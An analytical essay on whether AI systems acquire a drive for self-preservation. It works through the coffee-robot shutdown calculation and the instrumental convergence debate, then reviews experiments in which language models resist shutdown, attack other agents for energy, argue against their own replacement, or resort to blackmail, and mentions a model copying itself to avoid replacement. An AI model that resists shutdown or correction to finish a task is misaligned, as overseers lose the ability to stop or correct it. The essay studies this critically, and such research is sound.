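The robot locks the door. In general, it will prevent a shutdown whenever the cost is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task, which here is 0.05. Nothing in the calculation gives any value to the robot's survival, but small changes can reverse the result:

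| Change to the example | Lock the door | Leave it open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | Lock |
| Locking costs 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Leave open |
| Designers add a penalty of 0.1 for interfering | 0.89 | 0.95 | Leave open |
| The robot has already delivered the coffee | 0.99 | 1 | Leave open |
| A second robot would take over and succeed 90% of the time | 0.99 | 0.995 | Leave open |
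| Penalty of 0.1, but the task is worth 10 | 9.89 | 9.5 | Lock |

In effect, Zador's point about retaliation is that interference would be worse for the machine than Russell assumed. LeCun's safeguards act as a penalty on interference, which works only if it is large enough. A penalty of 0.1 stops working once the task is worth more than 2.2. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much the machine could gain by interfering.

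LeCun is right that the robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, but many jobs don't end. Suppose the robot has to deliver a coffee worth 1 every morning, and each morning there is a 5 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good before the delivery. Over 100 days it can expect to deliver about 19 coffees. If preventing the shutdown uses up 0.01 of that value each morning, the robot delivers all 100, for a total value of 99. The gain from staying on grows with the length of the job.

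### Is the coffee robot selfish?

The robot protects itself only to get the coffee delivered. If a second robot had more than an 80 per cent chance of completing the delivery, the first would do better to leave the door open and accept the risk. It would even switch itself off if that helped, for example by unplugging itself when the coffee machine needed the kitchen's only socket.

A nurse might similarly take the last protective mask in a hospital because she is the only person who can operate a patient's ventilator. If a colleague learned to operate the ventilator, the nurse would hand over the mask, whereas someone who had taken it out of fear for his own life would keep it.

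The robot can still make a selfish choice in the behavioural sense. Suppose its owner wants to switch it off because it is about to roll over her cat's tail. If the robot locks her out, it favours its own continuation at her expense. But staying on is an instrumental goal that serves the assigned goal of delivering coffee. Neither goal is the robot's own by the stake test, because the robot is no worse off if the coffee never arrives. Dennett's survival robot would have a similar reason to look after itself as long as it had a sleeper to protect.

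A selfish choice is therefore poor evidence of agency here, as it was when the network protected a number in its routing program by refusing calls.

### From one robot to a general thesis

Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that he started from economic theory and argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would also come to seek greater efficiency, protect its goal from change, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Even a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game ends. It also has a reason to resist a change of goal, because it would win fewer games if its goal became losing.

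The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use the name for claims of very different strength:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
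- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.
- Many are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The coffee calculation supports the claim that self-preservation would help an agent achieve its goals. Thorstad argues that people move too quickly from this kind of claim to the conclusion that the agent would actually pursue what helps it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may give up a large advantage in one to avoid harming another. The coffee robot has only one goal, so it has no such reason to hold back.

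Some people argue that designers will accidentally build machines more like the coffee robot than like Thorstad. In one experiment Thorstad cites, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. He accepts that such mistakes happen, but objects that the examples are mild and mostly involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused for moral reasons, which it explained in its answer.

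That reply shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone asks about it. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, since giving the right answer requires no sacrifice.

### Counting goals

In 2021, Turner and colleagues tried to make the general thesis more rigorous. They proved, roughly, that having more options helps an agent achieve most possible goals. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one outcome, so the best plan for most goals avoids shutdown.

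Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. If we rank the four outcomes at random, shutdown will come first in a quarter of the rankings, so staying on is best in the other three-quarters. With 99 rooms, staying on is best in 99 per cent of them.

Thorstad objects that nobody gives a machine its goals by shuffling the values it assigns to outcomes. He, for example, values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disapproves of robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling those values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for a machine.

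He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had 1,000 states and there were still only three rooms, entering Dreamland would be best in 99.7 per cent of the rankings. Unless we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, then, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what they will do. The objection is a good one, because a sensible robot would treat 1,000 ways of counting sheep as much the same, and the theorem cannot account for this.

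Thorstad concludes that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in the strong form that would threaten humanity. He doesn't claim to have examined every defence, and his objections don't undermine the coffee calculation, which gives a machine with an unfinished task and few other goals a reason to avoid shutdown. Experiments are needed to find out whether real machines act on such reasons.

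### Language models in a world without food

Language models are a good test because they didn't evolve by natural selection, but they learn from text written by people who did. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid.

The grid was 30 by 30 squares. Moving one square used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while a food source provided 50. An agent died when it ran out of energy. Agents could send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt, the text describing a model's situation, explained these rules but gave the agents no objective. Where food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and the population grew exponentially.

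In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami started two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test, adding one sentence to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps and warned them that reaching it meant crossing poison that would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the order to cross the poison |
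|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

Before attacking, one agent apologised to its victim and explained that it needed energy to survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the path was safe, nearly all the models followed the order to fetch the treasure, but GPT-4o-mini did so only half the time.

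The results don't fit a single survival instinct that is stronger in some models than in others, although Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked but usually refused to cross. Models might also differ in how reluctant they are to kill, in which case survival explains only part of what they did.

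Another problem with the poison test is that the poison may have killed the agents that obeyed before they reached the treasure. The three models that always obeyed got about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. If so, an agent that refused to cross lost nothing, because it wouldn't have reached the treasure by crossing either. Its caution could be the coffee robot's kind of self-preservation, or just a sensible response to an order it couldn't carry out.

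The rates also look more precise than they are. Each is a multiple of one-sixth, so each test probably had six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that models learn to reason about survival from human writing, which is full of such reasoning. The prompt included plenty of cues for it, including a warning that agents would "die" without energy, the option to kill, and a request for their "thoughts and feelings". The researchers saw similar behaviour in preliminary experiments with milder wording for the attack, but a warning of imminent death still gives an agent a familiar kind of story to continue.

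Later simulations have similar but not identical designs. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) also describes a world in which agents die when their food runs out, and its prompt contains no advice about strategy, cooperation or survival. This removes some cues from the prompt but not those from the model's training.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and vote on rules for managing it. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish for all five. Agents sacrificed one another and themselves, and a single sentence of framing affected how readily they did so. An agent that gives up its own life isn't following a simple survival instinct, though people in stories often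 sacrifice themselves too.

### Shutdown during an unfinished task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in tests, several leading language models sometimes resisted shutdown so that they could finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would shut down the machine. The shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers.

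They ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model went along with the shutdown at once:

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing a shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after they wiped it | 100% |
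| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates the model's defiance, because trying to save its answers or submit them early also counted as not complying. The result for wiping and replacing is more informative, because a model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted most in that version, and this one never resisted. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

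The researchers concluded that the model was uncertain which of its two instructions mattered more. Its written reasoning supports this. In runs where it hadn't complied, the reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This speculation appeared in 33 per cent of those runs when the model had no advance warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number when it did.

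BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication from a one-week project in December 2025. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions, and in none with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and the project tested only one model.

Clear instructions don't always work so well. DeepMind's researchers found that some other attempts at clearer wording were less effective than theirs, and Chin reports that xAI's Grok 4 still resisted about 90 per cent of the time despite a strong instruction to comply. The DeepMind researchers also say their results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

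In the comments on DeepMind's analysis, a critic argued that the model had inferred that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as Omohundro predicted, and had then given more weight to an explicit order. The critic rejected the explanation that the instructions were unclear. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt a particular task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

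The two explanations are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Gemini behaved much like the coffee robot. It had a reason to stay on only until the task was finished, as LeCun's reply about the delivered coffee implies, and a clear order to allow shutdown worked like a large enough penalty. The task gave Gemini its reason to stay on, and the unclear instructions explain why nothing outweighed that reason.

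### Playing the old system and the new one

A model may also favour its own survival when it has no task to finish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving a model the same decision twice. A company is deciding whether to replace its AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests, say, 81 instead of 80. The model gives its advice first as the current system and then as the proposed replacement. A consistent adviser should give the same answer both times.

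Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, asking each model to play both an old system and its possible replacement. They measured the self-preservation rate, which is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system and switching when it played the new one. The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. Models playing the old system often mentioned switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

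The researchers also asked models to judge as an outsider. When the two systems' scores were very close, models in this role often chose to keep the old system, which is reasonable because switching takes effort. As the gap grew, they came to choose the replacement, but biased models playing the old system needed a larger gap before doing the same. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from models resisting replacement when they played the old system, rather than overselling the new system when they played that one.

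More capable models weren't reliably more or less biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored similarly on a difficult science test (83.4 and 85.7 per cent), but their self-preservation rates were 3.5 and 77.7 per cent. Claude's low rate may not reflect good judgement. When the researchers used real systems and real test results, Claude agreed to let almost any rival replace it, including some with worse scores.

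Describing the replacement as an improved version of the old system reduced resistance. In one model, the resistance rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. In a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, although that version's results had varied by about 15 points between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent.

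These results are hard to see as a model protecting itself. In the main experiment, a line in the prompt told the model which system it was, and the same model defended the old system in one conversation and argued for scrapping it in the next, each time preserving the character it was playing. Migliarini and colleagues say that the rate measures choices and not the motives behind them.

### Telling the explanations apart

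There are at least four explanations for this behaviour. A model might work out that it needs to stay on to finish a task, as the coffee robot does. It might imitate how people and fictional machines respond to the threat of death. It might have conflicting instructions and pick the wrong one. Or it might value its own continuation for its own sake. These predict different results:

| Explanation | After the task is finished | If a successor would finish the task | If the wording or story changes |
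|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on serves the task | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Little change |
| Imitation of human text | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue | Large change |
| Conflicting instructions | Resistance stops | Depends on the instructions | Changes if the priorities become clearer |
| Continuation for its own sake | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Little change |

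DeepMind's results favour an explanation that combines the task and the conflicting instructions. Imitation fits the foraging simulations better, since one sentence about a game may have had such a large effect on GPT-4o. It also fits the role-swapping experiment, in which models had no task that depended on their survival.

Some models have acted to keep other models running, which a desire for their own survival wouldn't explain. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers called this "peer preservation" and suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and strangers. The researchers also considered another possible explanation, a general reluctance to harm other agents.

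If models learn self-preservation from text, training them on different text should change it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. The answers mention what a shutdown would destroy, such as unfinished work and what the model had learned about its users. Another model questioned the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown and replacement, and a judge rated how strongly they defended themselves. Models trained on answers rewritten to give reasons showed the strongest self-preservation.

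Training can also reduce self-preserving behaviour. According to Chin, after Anthropic trained a Claude model on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, the model resorted to blackmail in 19 per cent of tests, down from 65 per cent. Because the training combined principles with stories, we can't tell how much of the change came from imitating the characters in the stories.

A better test would rule out as many other explanations as possible. The model would have finished its task, a capable successor would be ready for the next one, and the instructions would clearly permit shutdown without ordering it. The wording would not mention death or give the model a character to play. The model could stay on only by undoing some of its own finished work. If it did this repeatedly, in many different settings, neither the task nor confused instructions could explain it.

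The model would also have to believe the situation was real. Telling the reasoning model in the role-swapping experiment that it was being evaluated reduced its self-preservation rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, so a model that recognises a test may hide what it would otherwise do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also notes that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

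Even a positive result wouldn't fully distinguish imitation from a goal of the model's own. A model trained on enough arguments for its own survival might pass, and it would then pursue survival as an end in itself, wherever the habit came from. By the stake test, the goal would be the model's own only if shutdown were also bad for the model.

### Hinton and his critics

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that the coffee robot's reasoning already applies to language models. He told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. He said it really didn't want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his account with transcripts of the kind of test he described. The researchers had told the model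 that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a message explaining how it could copy itself.

When the essay's author asked whether Claude had a survival instinct, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we give it, and so will "derive this goal" even if nobody supplies it.

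The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to get a coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her. Mitchell thinks we imagine a will to survive in chatbots because they use language so well. She points out that nobody worries about a video generator trying to avoid shutdown before it finishes a video.

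Her example is a good reply to the strong thesis for the same reason as Thorstad's bank robbery. People have many other goals, and taking over the world is a very inefficient way to get a coffee. The example is less effective against Hinton's modest claim that an agent with a task has some reason to stay on. The essay concludes that AI won't develop a will to live, or deceive us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell it to. That seems slightly too reassuring, because in DeepMind's experiment Gemini had only some maths problems to finish and nobody told it to protect itself.

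Ezequiel Di Paolo, who helped develop the three conditions for agency, gave Quanta a deeper objection. He thinks a machine could care about surviving only if it had a precarious body that maintained itself, as a cell does. Survival would then be the machine's basic goal rather than a step towards another one. A language model isn't like this, because producing the wrong words doesn't damage it.

Hinton and Di Paolo could both be right, since Hinton describes what a machine might do and Di Paolo describes what would make it care. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works but gradually loses any skill it doesn't practise, including the skills it needs to keep itself going. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. The coffee robot would let someone switch it off if another machine could reliably make the delivery, but Di Paolo's robot would still have a reason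 to avoid overheating.
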